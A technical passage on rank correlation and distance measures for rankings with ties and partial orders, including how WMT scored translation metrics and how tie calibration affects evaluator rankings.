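A distance counts disagreements, so lower is better. For total orders, Kendall's distance is simply D. Fagin and colleagues extended it to rankings with ties in 2006 by adding a penalty p, between 0 and 1, for each pair that one side ties and the other orders. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is:

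K(p) = D + p(T_h + T_m)

The distance from the reference is 1 for m1 and 6p for m2, so m2 is closer if p is below 1/6 and m1 is closer if p is above 1/6. More generally, one reversed pair adds as much distance as 1/p missed ties.

Requiring K(p) to be a metric narrows the choice of p. A metric is a distance that is zero only for identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third ranking is never shorter than going directly. Cicirello (2019) reports in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* that Fagin and colleagues showed K(p) is a metric when p is between 1/2 and 1. Smaller values break the triangle inequality even with two items. The distance from "Ash ahead" to "Birch ahead" is 1, but going through a tie gives a total of 2p, which is less than 1 when p is below 1/2. At p = 0 the measure isn't even a distance, since a ranking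 that ties everything is at distance zero from every other ranking.

In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) call K(p) a near metric when p is between 0 and 1/2. Such a measure obeys a relaxed triangle inequality and stays within constant multiples of a true metric. At p = 0.1, for example, K(p) is at most the distance at p = 1/2 and at least a fifth of it.

An evaluator who only compares rankings with one fixed reference may not need the triangle inequality, but a small penalty also favors rankings that leave items tied. At p = 0.1, m2's distance from the reference is 0.6 and m1's is 1. A ranking that ties all six items misses the order of nine pairs, so its distance is 0.9 and it beats m1 despite containing no information. At p = 1/2, the distances are 3 for m2, 1 for m1 and 4.5 for the all-tied ranking. m1 beats m2 throughout the range where K(p) is a metric.

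The upper limit of 1 comes from a separate axiom, which Gazeel uses to rule out penalizing a missed tie more than a reversal. The triangle inequality would still hold for penalties above 1.

The choice between p = 1/2 and p = 1 affects how often a ranking should contain ties. Suppose there is a 45% chance that experts would put the first of two answers ahead, a 15% chance that they would put the second ahead, and a 40% chance that they would call them equal. Tying the answers gives an expected penalty of 0.60p, because the experts prefer one of them 60% of the time. Putting the first answer ahead gives an expected penalty of 0.15 + 0.40p. The tie therefore has the lower expected penalty at p = 1/2 (0.30 against 0.35), but putting the first answer ahead does at p = 1 (0.55 against 0.60). In general, a tie is the best choice at p = 1/2 unless one of the orders is more than 50% likely, whereas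 the best choice at p = 1 is whichever of the three outcomes is most likely.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed a distance in 1962 that amounts to fixing p at 1/2. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, write it as:

d(a, b) = (1/γ) Σ |sign(a_i − a_j) − sign(b_i − b_j)|

The sum runs over every pair in both directions, so a reversal adds 4 and a one-sided tie adds 2. With γ = 4, the distance is D + (T_h + T_m)/2, which is 1 for m1 and 3 for m2. Kemeny and Snell used γ = 2, which doubles both values, so readers need to know the scale before comparing distances from different papers.

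The value of 1/2 follows from one of Kemeny and Snell's axioms. If one ranking lies between two others, its distances from those two must add up to the distance between them. A tie lies between "Ash ahead" and "Birch ahead", so moving from either order to a tie must count as half a reversal. Gazeel arrived at nearly the same value by looking for the penalty at which two random rankings have an average correlation of zero. That penalty was 0.625 for two items and about 0.53 for seven, and it appeared to approach 0.5 for longer lists, though this limit is extrapolated and not proven.

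The Hausdorff distance measures the worst case. Each ranking with ties stands for the set of its linear extensions, and the distance is the largest gap between an order in either set and the closest order in the other. This equals D + max(T_h, T_m). Here it is 1 for m1. It is 6 for m2 because the true order of the four tied items could be the exact reverse of m2's.

*Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, the 2004 conference forerunner of the paper by Fagin and colleagues, proves that several such metrics stay within constant multiples of each other. The Hausdorff distance, for instance, is at least the Kemeny–Snell distance with γ = 4 and at most twice that distance. The choice of metric can still change which ranking comes out best. A ranking with scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2 keeps the four-way tie but wrongly puts the fifth item first. Its distance is 4 on both measures, so it is worse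 than m2 on Kemeny–Snell, where m2's distance is 3, but better on Hausdorff, where m2's distance is 6.

None of these distances should be described as a number of swaps. For total orders, D is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Cicirello shows that this is not always true with ties, giving two rankings of seven items that have eight reversed pairs, although four exchanges between items one rank apart are enough to turn one into the other.

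The pair counts can be computed quickly even for long lists. A million items have about 500 billion pairs, but the evaluator can count the tied ones from the group sizes, since a group of g items contains g(g − 1)/2 pairs. Summing this over the groups in the reference gives T_h + T_hm, over the groups in the ranking gives T_m + T_hm, and over the sets of items that share a group in both gives T_hm. To find D, the evaluator sorts the items by reference score, breaks ties by the ranking's own score, and counts the pairs that are then out of order in the ranking. C is the number of pairs that are neither tied nor out of order. Bansal and Fernández-Baca describe an algorithm for D that takes close to linear time when either ranking has only a few groups, as severity grades do.

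### The dispute over tau-b

Emond and Mason proposed tau_x in 2002 to replace tau-b. According to Escobedo and colleagues, tau-b treats a tie as indifference, while tau_x treats it as a positive statement that each item is at least as good as the other. Tau-b therefore scores a tie as 0, so a tie that appears in both rankings adds nothing to the numerator, whereas tau_x counts it as full agreement.

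Tau_x is also the Kemeny–Snell distance on another scale. The total number of pairs is N = C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm, and K at p = 1/2 is D + (T_h + T_m)/2. Therefore:

1 − 2K/N = (N − 2D − T_h − T_m)/N = (C + T_hm − D)/N = tau_x

For m1, this gives 1 − 2/15 = 0.87, and for m2, 1 − 6/15 = 0.60. Accuracy can also be written in terms of K, as 1 − K/N with p = 1. Choosing between tau_x and accuracy therefore means choosing p, and the two can disagree only when some pairs are tied in one ranking but not the other.

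According to Escobedo and colleagues, Emond and Mason objected to tau-b partly because it gives 0/0 whenever either ranking ties every item, even when that ranking is compared with itself. Such rankings are common in practice, for example when a grader gives all four answers to a question the same mark. Researchers who average tau-b over many questions usually drop the undefined cases, and Deutsch and colleagues found that an automatic metric could therefore raise its average by tying every item in the hardest groups.

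Tau-b also makes a poor distance, because 1 − tau-b can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one ranking is Ash, Birch, Cedar and another is Birch, Ash, Cedar. Their tau-b is 0.33, so the distance between them is 0.67. A third ranking that ties Ash and Birch ahead of Cedar has a tau-b of 0.82 with each of them, so its distance from each is 0.18. Using unrounded values, those two distances add up to 0.37, which is much less than 0.67.

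However, any evaluator can see a good case for keeping tau-b by scoring three test rankings: a copy of the reference, a ranking that ties everything, and the reference reversed.

| Measure | Copy | All tied | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| tau-b | 1.00 | Undefined | −1.00 |
| tau-c | 0.75 | Undefined | −0.75 |
| gamma | 1.00 | Undefined | −1.00 |
| tau_x | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
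| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) explains when tau-b reaches its extreme values. If each ranking is written as a list with 1, 0 or −1 for every pair, tau-b is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It therefore equals 1 only when the rankings have the same order and the same ties, and −1 only when one is the exact reverse of the other. Gamma lacks this property, which is why it gives m2 a perfect score.

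Tau_x gives the upside-down ranking only −0.20, because the six shared ties offset most of the nine reversals. Gazeel, whose own coefficient has the same form as tau_x, accepts this as a shortcoming and shows that rescaling the denominator cannot fix it. Accuracy does worse, since it gives the upside-down ranking and the all-tied ranking the same score. An evaluator who reports tau_x or accuracy should publish the all-tied ranking's score as a baseline. For this reference, its tau_x is 0.40.

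Tau-b is a reasonable measure of whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, especially when one scale is much coarser than the other. But it is the wrong measure of whether a ranking reproduces the reference's ties. m1 reproduces all six and m2 reproduces none, yet m1's tau-b is only 0.003 higher.

### A shared rank or an unknown order

These formulas reflect two ideas of what a tie is. Kendall assumed that tied items have a true order that the judge could not make out, and tau-a and tau-b both come from this tradition. The other idea is that tied items really belong at the same rank. Gazeel gives the example of two juries at a skating competition who award whole points. If one jury gives two skaters the same total, it has placed them level, and a second jury that separates them disagrees with the first.

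How to score the six tied pairs depends on how the reference was made. If they are genuine ties, m1 earns credit for reproducing them under either tau_x or accuracy. If their order is only unresolved, they should be left out, and both metrics then use the nine remaining pairs. Of these, m2 gets all nine right and m1 gets eight, so m2 scores higher.

A reference can contain both kinds. Say experts have confirmed t of the six pairs as equal, and the others are unresolved.

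| Confirmed ties, t | Accuracy, m1 | Accuracy, m2 | tau_x, m1 | tau_x, m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

One confirmed tie is enough to draw the two level on accuracy, and two are enough on tau_x. This is the 1/p rule again: m1's single reversal costs as much as one missed tie at p = 1 and two at p = 1/2. An evaluator who doesn't know which ties are genuine doesn't know which ranking is better either. (Items missing from a ranking altogether are another matter, and Escobedo and colleagues show that tau_x handles them badly.)

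The right score also depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose a program uses it to pick the better of two answers and flips a coin when the ranking ties them. Ordering two equal answers then does no harm, but tying two unequal ones leads to the wrong choice half the time. The expected number of wrong choices is D + T_m/2, which is 1 for m1 and 0 for m2. No value of p can express this, because p penalizes both kinds of one-sided tie equally. In a published leaderboard, however, an invented order can do harm, since buyers may pay more for a model that is no better than its neighbour.

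The choice between versions of tau matters most when the evaluator compares individual items. Gazeel examined results from TREC 2014, an evaluation that scores each search system on every query. One score, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, can take only 11 values, so systems often tie on a query. Averaging over queries leaves few ties, and the different versions of tau then give similar values.

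### When the top of the list matters most

The measures so far count a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. Vigna's index is a version of tau-b that gives each pair a weight. The weight is the sum of 1/(r + 1) over the pair's two items, where r is an item's rank and the top item has rank 0. The evaluator then replaces C, D, T_h and T_m in the tau-b formula with the total weights of the corresponding pairs.

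The index needs a separate rank for each item, even when items tie, and breaking ties at random would make the score arbitrary. Vigna orders the items by the first ranking, breaks ties using the second, and computes the index. He then swaps the two rankings, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results. If two items tie in both rankings, their order does not affect the score.

With error points, where 0 is best, m1 scores 0.88 and m2 scores 0.70. m1's only mistake involves the two worst items and has little weight, while m2 adds an order among the best four that the reference doesn't have. If the same numbers were quality points, with 2 the best, m1's mistake would be at the top, and m2 would score higher, 0.88 to 0.68. Reversing both scales doesn't change any of the unweighted measures. Vigna's index treats higher scores as better, so evaluators must negate error points before using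 it.

Vigna developed the index to compare rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages, where 99.95% of pages have the same number of incoming links as some other page. Ranking by incoming links and by PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, produced very similar lists of top pages. Noise among obscure pages reduced ordinary tau between the full rankings to only 0.75, while the weighted index was 0.95.

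Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010, compares the sets of items in the top one, top two, top three and so on of two lists, and gives each further depth a smaller weight. Gazeel quotes its rule that tied items all count as occurring at the first rank they occupy. The agreement at each depth is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets. At depth 1, the reference's set and m1's both contain all four top items, so m1's agreement is 1. m2's set contains one item, so its agreement is 2 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.4. m2's agreement also reaches 1 at depth 4, and m1's falls to 0.8 at depth 5, where the swapped items enter. Since the early depths have more weight, m1 scores higher however fast the weights fall.

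Vigna points out that rank-biased overlap is not a correlation, because reversing a list need not produce the lowest possible score. Its weights also fall exponentially with depth, which suits short lists or readers who look only at the first few results. The original tie rule assumes that tied items share a rank. In 2024, Corsi and Urbano added versions for items that are tied only because their order is unknown. The agreement at depth 1, averaged over all the ways of breaking the ties, is 0.25 for both m1 and m2, so m1's advantage there disappears.

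## Scoring a ranking when some items cannot be compared

The formulas for ties work because ties sort the items in a reference into groups. If a reference has incomparable or unresolved pairs, its items may not form groups, and its distance from a ranking can then be very hard to compute.

How often this happens depends partly on the number of criteria. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compared groups of eight AI-written answers to programming problems, putting one answer ahead of another if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more. On the APPS Introductory and AceCode datasets, about 14–23% of the groups formed a partial order that was not a ranking with ties. On MBPP, which has only three tests per problem, the share was at most about 7%. In nearly all the other groups, the answers either had identical results or formed a ranking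 with ties, so the simpler formulas would have been enough.

### Treating one valid order as the answer

A common shortcut is to pick one linear extension of the reference and treat it as the only right answer. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) asked language models to reorder shuffled recipe steps and scored them against a single correct sequence, using Kendall's tau among other measures. If a cook can chop the onions before or after heating the oven, a model that swaps these steps loses points for a valid answer.

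*Optimization-Free Topological Sort for Causal Discovery via the Schur Complement* (2026), which is about recovering the order of causes and effects from data, calculates this penalty for a simple case. Of d items, W can come in any order among themselves, and every other pair has a fixed order. Two valid orders picked at random then have an average tau of:

1 − W(W − 1) / (d(d − 1))

With ten items, five of them free, the average is 0.78. With eight free, it falls to 0.38, although neither order contains a mistake.

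### The nearest and farthest extensions

Two distances use all the extensions instead of an arbitrary one. For a total order σ and a partial reference κ, they are:

nearest-neighbour distance = min K(τ, σ)

Hausdorff distance = max K(τ, σ)

Here τ runs over the linear extensions of κ, and K is Kendall's distance, which for total orders is the minimum number of swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one order into the other. If both orders are partial, the nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest K between any extension of one and any extension of the other. As with ties, the Hausdorff distance is the largest K from an extension of either order to the closest extension of the other.

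Suppose a comes before b in the reference, and c cannot be compared with either. The extensions are abc, acb, and cab. The table shows the scores for all six possible outputs.

| Output | Relations violated | Nearest | Farthest | Average over extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
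| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

The output b, c, a violates the reference's only relation, that a comes before b, but it is two adjacent swaps from the nearest full ranking consistent with the reference and three from the farthest.

The nearest-neighbour distance compares an output with the closest valid order, so every valid order scores zero. The Hausdorff distance compares it with the farthest valid order, so no output scores zero. The best output under the Hausdorff distance puts c in the middle, which limits the worst case, and all three wrong outputs get the same score.

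The choice of distance depends on why the pairs are open. If they are unresolved, a true order exists, and an output's distance from it lies between the nearest and farthest values. The distance is 2 or 3 for b, c, a and 0 or 1 for a, c, b, so a, c, b is closer whichever order is true. If c is incomparable with the others, it has no true position, and the number of violated relations is the fairer score.

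The Hausdorff distance is a metric, but the nearest-neighbour distance is not. The nearest-neighbour distance is zero whenever two orders share an extension, even if the orders differ, and it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the orders a, b, c and c, b, a are 3 apart, but each is at distance zero from the order that leaves all three items unrelated.

### Why one violation can cost two swaps

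When the reference is a ranking with ties, the nearest-neighbour distance of a totally ordered output equals the number of reference relations it violates. To build the nearest extension, the evaluator keeps the tied groups in the reference's order and sorts the items within each group as the output does. Tied pairs then match the output, so only the violated relations add to the distance.

This fails for the output b, c, a. Keeping its order for both open pairs would put b before c and c before a, and so b before a, which contradicts the reference. One of the open pairs must also change, which adds the second swap. Ties cannot cause this conflict, because c cannot tie with both a and b when a is ahead of b.

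The problem is hard because many such conflicts can overlap in larger references. Brandenburg and colleagues draw an arrow between every two items. Its direction comes from the reference if the reference orders the pair, and otherwise from the output. In the example, the arrows run from a to b, b to c and c back to a, forming a loop. The task is to remove every loop by changing as few of the output's arrows as possible, without changing any of the reference's. One change may break several loops, so the evaluator can't settle each pair separately. Computer scientists call this a constrained feedback arc set problem.

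| Orders compared | Nearest-neighbour distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak orders | O(n log n) | O(n log n) |
| A total and a partial order | NP-complete, with a 2-approximation | coNP-complete |

O(n log n) means that the time grows only slightly faster than the number of items, n. The entries in the bottom row concern whether the distance is at most some number k. A single extension within k swaps proves that the nearest-neighbour distance is at most k, while a single extension more than k swaps away proves that the Hausdorff distance is greater than k. Finding such an extension is difficult, and a polynomial-time method for either problem would prove that P = NP.

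The 2-approximation finds an extension at most twice as far away as the nearest one. It first solves an easier problem in which a pair can be partly in one order and partly in the other. It then builds a real extension by repeatedly choosing one item and placing the rest before or after it. This guarantee is too weak to compare rankings with similar distances, because the algorithm may return 20 for a ranking whose true distance is 10 and 12 for one whose true distance is 12.

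Exact answers are still practical for small references. A program can build the order one item at a time and store only the smallest distance for each set of items placed so far. Twenty items have about a million such sets. Storing the largest distance instead gives the Hausdorff distance.

Merging several experts' partial orders into one total order is also hard. Brandenburg and colleagues show that minimizing the sum of the nearest-neighbour distances is NP-complete even with two experts. If both experts give total orders, the problem is trivial because either order minimizes the sum.

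### Counting violations only

The simplest substitute is to count violated relations and ignore pairs that cannot be compared. *Optimization-Free Topological Sort* does this with causal links. The count should be reported with the number of relations in the reference, since a random order violates half of them on average. One of the paper's tests, with 1,000 variables, produced about 489 violations, while a random order would have produced about 500.

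This measure gives the same score to outputs that differ only on open pairs. That is right if the pairs are incomparable, but it leaves little to score when the reference has few relations. In the example with a, b and c, half of all possible outputs get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't count any harm from publishing a strict order that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Averaging over extensions

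Another substitute is the average distance from a sample of linear extensions. It uses the open pairs, but gives some valid orders better scores than others. In the table, the order a, c, b has an average distance of 0.67, while the other two valid orders each have 1. This difference is reasonable only if a true order exists and each extension is equally likely to be it.

The sampling method can also add bias. The easy method is to build each order from the top, choosing at random among the items whose predecessors are already in place. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to generate artificial records of AI agents' actions. The method does not give every extension the same chance. In the example, half the samples start with c, which forces the order c, a, b. The other half split evenly between a, b, c and a, c, b. The average distance becomes 0.75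 for c, a, b and 1.25 for a, b, c, although the two tie when the extensions have equal weight.

Weighting the extensions equally requires a sampler designed to do so, or a full list of the extensions if there are few. Even counting them is #P-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. When the reference is small, the program that stores penalties for sets of items can also count the extensions exactly and sample them with exactly equal probability.

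### Comparing the orders as graphs

Malmi, Tatti and Gionis proposed comparing preferences as directed acyclic graphs, in which items are joined by arrows that never form a loop. This avoids extensions because the evaluator can check the two graphs pair by pair.

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, apply the penalty p to partial orders. As with ties, each pair that only one of the two orders ranks adds p to the distance, and they set p at 1/2 or more but below 1. The distance is quick to calculate if the relations are already listed. A total order ranks every pair, so each pair the reference leaves unranked adds p, and even a valid total order cannot score zero. These pairs add the same amount for all total orders, so their ranking depends only on violations.

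Graph comparisons also depend on which arrows the evaluator counts. The transitive closure contains every relation, including those implied by a chain of others, while the transitive reduction contains only the direct ones, which are the lines drawn in a Hasse diagram.

| Output | Direct relations matched | All relations matched |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| b, c, d, a | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

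The first output swaps one neighbouring pair, and the second moves the best item to the bottom. Yet the second scores higher if the score counts only direct relations.

Researchers use both the closure and the reduction. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) scores the closure because the aim is to recover which items precede which. Li and colleagues score the reduction when they want the shortest readable description of a workflow, and use the closure to test whether a sequence of actions follows that workflow. The closure is better for scoring a ranking of models.

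Some graph measures are unsuitable for scoring rankings. Tibély and colleagues describe one that gives a distance of zero to any two orders whose Hasse diagrams have the same shape, whichever items fill the positions, so a ranking and its reverse would match perfectly. Their own measure compares, for each item, the sets of items that the two orders place below it. It takes at most cubic time and gives more weight to differences near the top. The comparison uses mutual information, which measures how well one set predicts the other. Opposite sets also predict each other well, so an evaluator should test the measure on a reversed ranking before relying on it.

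### When the output also leaves pairs open

An automatic evaluator may also leave pairs unordered, because it has no basis for ordering them or because its repeated runs disagree. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues point out in *Predicting Partial Orders* that a ranker can avoid every mistake by ordering nothing, so they score correctness and completeness separately. The nearest-neighbour distance gives such a ranker a perfect score, since an empty order shares an extension with any reference.

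Let R be the set of relations in the reference and A the set in the output, both including implied relations. Two shares then describe the result:

recovered = |A ∩ R| / |R|

unsupported = |A \ R| / |A|

The recovered share is recall, and the unsupported share is 1 minus precision. An unsupported relation may reverse one in the reference or order a pair that the reference leaves open (an over-claim). Vergne (2016), in *Mitigation Procedures to Rank Experts through Information Retrieval Measures*, warns that precision and recall can treat a reversed relation and a missing one alike. Reversals therefore need a separate column.

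Take the both-tests reference for the four imaginary models again. It has four relations (Ash ahead of Cedar, and all three others ahead of Elm) and two open pairs. Four automatic evaluators produce these outputs:

- Silent orders nothing.
- Cautious puts Ash ahead of Elm and leaves every other pair open.
- Complete gives the order Ash, Cedar, Birch, Elm.
- Flawed gives the order Ash, Birch, Elm, Cedar.

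| Evaluator | Recovered | Unsupported | Reversed | F1 | Distance with p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 of 4 | none stated | 0 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Complete | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Flawed | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

If the score counts only reversals, Silent and Cautious tie with Complete and beat Flawed. Cautious beats Flawed even though it recovers only the easiest relation, the one between the strongest and weakest models on the coding test.

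If the two shares are combined into one number, which system scores better depends on the formula. F1 puts Flawed ahead of Cautious, but the distance with p = 1/2 puts Cautious ahead. Loreggia and colleagues divide the distance by the number of pairs that at least one of the two orders ranks. This gives 1.5/4 = 0.38 for Cautious and 2/6 = 0.33 for Flawed, so Flawed is ahead again, because its over-claims increase the divisor as well as the distance. Publishing both shares lets readers decide how much an extra correct relation is worth.

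If the reference's open pairs are unresolved and the evaluator leaves them out, Complete has no unsupported relations, and Flawed has one in four.

### Choosing how much to leave open

A threshold lets us compare automatic evaluators at the same level of caution. Cheng and colleagues train several versions of a ranker on resampled data and record, for each pair of items, how often one ranks above the other. They keep the orderings that appear in a large enough share of the versions to reach the threshold, then add any that those imply. *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* (Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) instead applies thresholds to probabilities from a model of all possible rankings.

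The same method works with repeated runs of a language model. Suppose in ten runs, Ash comes ahead of Elm every time and ahead of Cedar nine times. Cedar and Birch each come ahead of Elm eight times, and Ash and Cedar each come ahead of Birch six times.

| Threshold | Recovered | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 runs | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
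| 6 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

One set of runs can therefore produce either the Cautious output or the Complete one. It is worth comparing two automatic evaluators' unsupported shares at equal recovered shares before calling one better than the other.

Cheng and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that produces no loops, because it keeps the most information. With these runs, that rule would return the complete order and both over-claims. The rule suits their setting, where a true total order exists and open pairs only reflect uncertainty. It can also leave every item unordered. If three runs give a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, each item beats the next in two of the three runs, which forms a loop. Avoiding the loop means requiring all three runs to agree, and they don't agree on any pair.

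Another way to choose the threshold is to weigh the harm each kind of mistake does. In the automated workflows that Li and colleagues study, a false dependency makes the software wait when two steps could run at once, but a missed one can start a step too early and crash the task. For workflows whose true order is unknown, they include any dependency with an estimated probability of at least 1/3. If only these two harms matter, that threshold is right when a missed dependency is twice as harmful as a false one. Someone ranking models for publication may well want a higher threshold, because an invented order can mislead buyers.

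A system can also abstain by leaving items out of its ranking. *Raven* (2026), which scores plans that divide work among specialist agents, measures order accuracy only on the specialists that appear in both the plan and the reference. Omitting a specialist whose place is uncertain could raise that score, so the benchmark also scores the choice of specialists. Its references can list several acceptable relations for the same pair, so a plan can use any of them without penalty.

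The reference may also contain over-claims. If an evaluator infers it from several experts' total orders, an open pair looks ordered unless the experts disagree about it. If five experts each order such a pair independently and at random, all five will agree one time in 16. An output that rightly leaves the pair open then loses credit for a missing relation. Li and colleagues faced the same problem with language models, each of which tends to repeat its own order of steps. They collected runs from several models until new runs revealed no more open pairs.

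## Testing automatic evaluators on tied judgments

Few automatic evaluators leave pairs unranked on purpose, but some tie far more often than others. Deutsch and colleagues compared the tie rates of experts and automatic evaluators on data from WMT22, the 2022 round of the annual machine translation shared task. Experts tied 53% of English–German pairs, 42% of Chinese–English pairs and 44% of English–Russian pairs. On English–German, Metric-X and COMET-22, two models trained to predict human scores as decimals, tied 0.7% and 1.3% of pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6%. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their severity weights, tied 71.9%.

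Coarse scores can hide differences that a language model can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. When the same judge saw both answers together, on 3,662 pairs that it had tied but where the reference preferred one answer, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

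A fair test of automatic evaluators should therefore not depend too much on whether they output decimals or whole grades. WMT's records show how much its tests depended on this for over a decade.

### How WMT treated ties from 2010 to 2022

WMT changed its version of Kendall's tau four times in these years. Until 2021, every version skipped the pairs that people had tied. The versions differed in how they treated pairs that people had ordered but the automatic evaluator had tied.

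Suppose people pick the better output in each of 100 pairs. An automatic evaluator orders 45 pairs correctly, reverses 15 and calls 40 ties. If it broke its ties by tossing a coin, it would on average get 65 right and 35 wrong.

| WMT years | Treatment of the evaluator's 40 ties | Score | Score after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | Count as reversals | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2013 | Left out | 0.50 | 0.30 |
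| 2014–2016 | Count as neither right nor wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Breaking ties by coin toss adds no information, but it raises the score by 0.40 under the 2010 rule and lowers it by 0.20 under the 2013 rule. The effect can be larger for real evaluators. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that random tie-breaking would have raised MaTESe's score from −0.459 to about 0.15 under the 2010 rule, while COMET-22, which rarely ties, would have gained about 0.005.

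Some organisers skipped pairs that people had tied because they did not want to penalise an automatic evaluator for scoring two equally good translations slightly differently. Later organisers kept only pairs with a large gap between the human scores, because smaller gaps between crowdworkers' scores were unreliable. Since 2020, WMT has had scores from expert translators, whose ties are more trustworthy, so skipping those ties discards good evidence.

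### Undefined correlations

WMT usually computed tau separately for each source text, using all its translations (about 15 in 2022), and then averaged over the texts. The average left out texts where tau-b was undefined. An automatic evaluator with tau-b values of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1 on three texts averages 0.3. If it instead gives every translation of the third text the same score, tau-b is undefined for that text and the average rises to 0.5.

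To test this loophole on real data, Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few buckets of equal width, which tied translations of similar quality. Fewer texts then had a defined correlation, and the average over those texts rose by a large margin.

An evaluator can also gain an unintended advantage when some texts are missing from its evaluation. At WMT22, MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 on 773 texts, and Metric-X had 0.270 on 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296, so MaTESe's higher official rank was an artefact of the missing texts.

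Deutsch and colleagues instead recommend pairwise accuracy, which is always defined. Without a tie threshold, though, it put evaluators with decimal scores at a disadvantage. The table shows ranks among 18 evaluators on English–German translation. "Constant" is an evaluator that gives every translation the same score.

| Evaluator | tau-b | 2010 rule | Accuracy, raw scores | Accuracy with tie calibration |
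|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Constant | 17 | 18 | 4 | 18 |

On raw scores, the constant evaluator, which ties every pair, comes fourth with an accuracy of 0.534 because people tied 53% of the pairs. Metric-X gets 0.325 because it ties almost none. After tie calibration, Metric-X rises to first place with 0.605, and the constant evaluator drops to last.

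### How tie calibration works

Tie calibration chooses the tie threshold that gives an automatic evaluator its highest accuracy. It calculates the difference in raw scores for every pair of translations of the same text. It then goes through these differences from smallest to largest, marking each pair as tied and recalculating the accuracy each time.

An automatic evaluator might score five translations of one sentence 0.91, 0.87, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69. Annotators might find no errors in the first three, one minor error in the fourth and two in the fifth. They would then rate the first three as equal, so three of the ten pairs are ties.

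| Threshold | Newly tied pair | Do people tie it? | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 7 of 10 |
| 0.04 | 1 and 2 | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 2 and 3 | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| 0.06 | 3 and 4 | No | 8 of 10 |
| 0.07 | 4 and 5 | No | 7 of 10 |
| 0.09 | 1 and 3 | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| 0.11 | 2 and 4 | No | 7 of 10 |
| 0.22 | The other four | No | 3 of 10 |

The best threshold is 0.05. In a real test, the search covers the pairs from all the texts together and returns one threshold per evaluator, such as 0.04 for Metric-X and 0.11 for COMET-22. MaTESe's threshold was 0 because it already produced many ties. Most of Metric-X's new ties were between translations with high scores, which suggests that they were mainly pairs without errors. When there are too many pairs to check, a random 10% is enough. In tests by Deutsch and colleagues, using this sample changed the accuracy by less than 0.0001.

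The constant evaluator in the last row of the table ties every pair, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people tied. A full search can never return a lower accuracy than this, however bad the evaluator is. REUSE, another entry at WMT22, had a negative tau-b, meaning that it reversed more pairs than it ordered correctly. Its calibrated accuracy was still 0.534, the same as the constant evaluator's. The best evaluator reached only 0.605, so the scores of all the evaluators spanned about seven percentage points.

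### Problems with the threshold

The ties that calibration produces are not transitive. At a threshold of 0.05, translation 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 1 is ahead of 3. This is not a problem when counting pairs, but the result is not a weak order, so publishing it as a set of tiers would be misleading.

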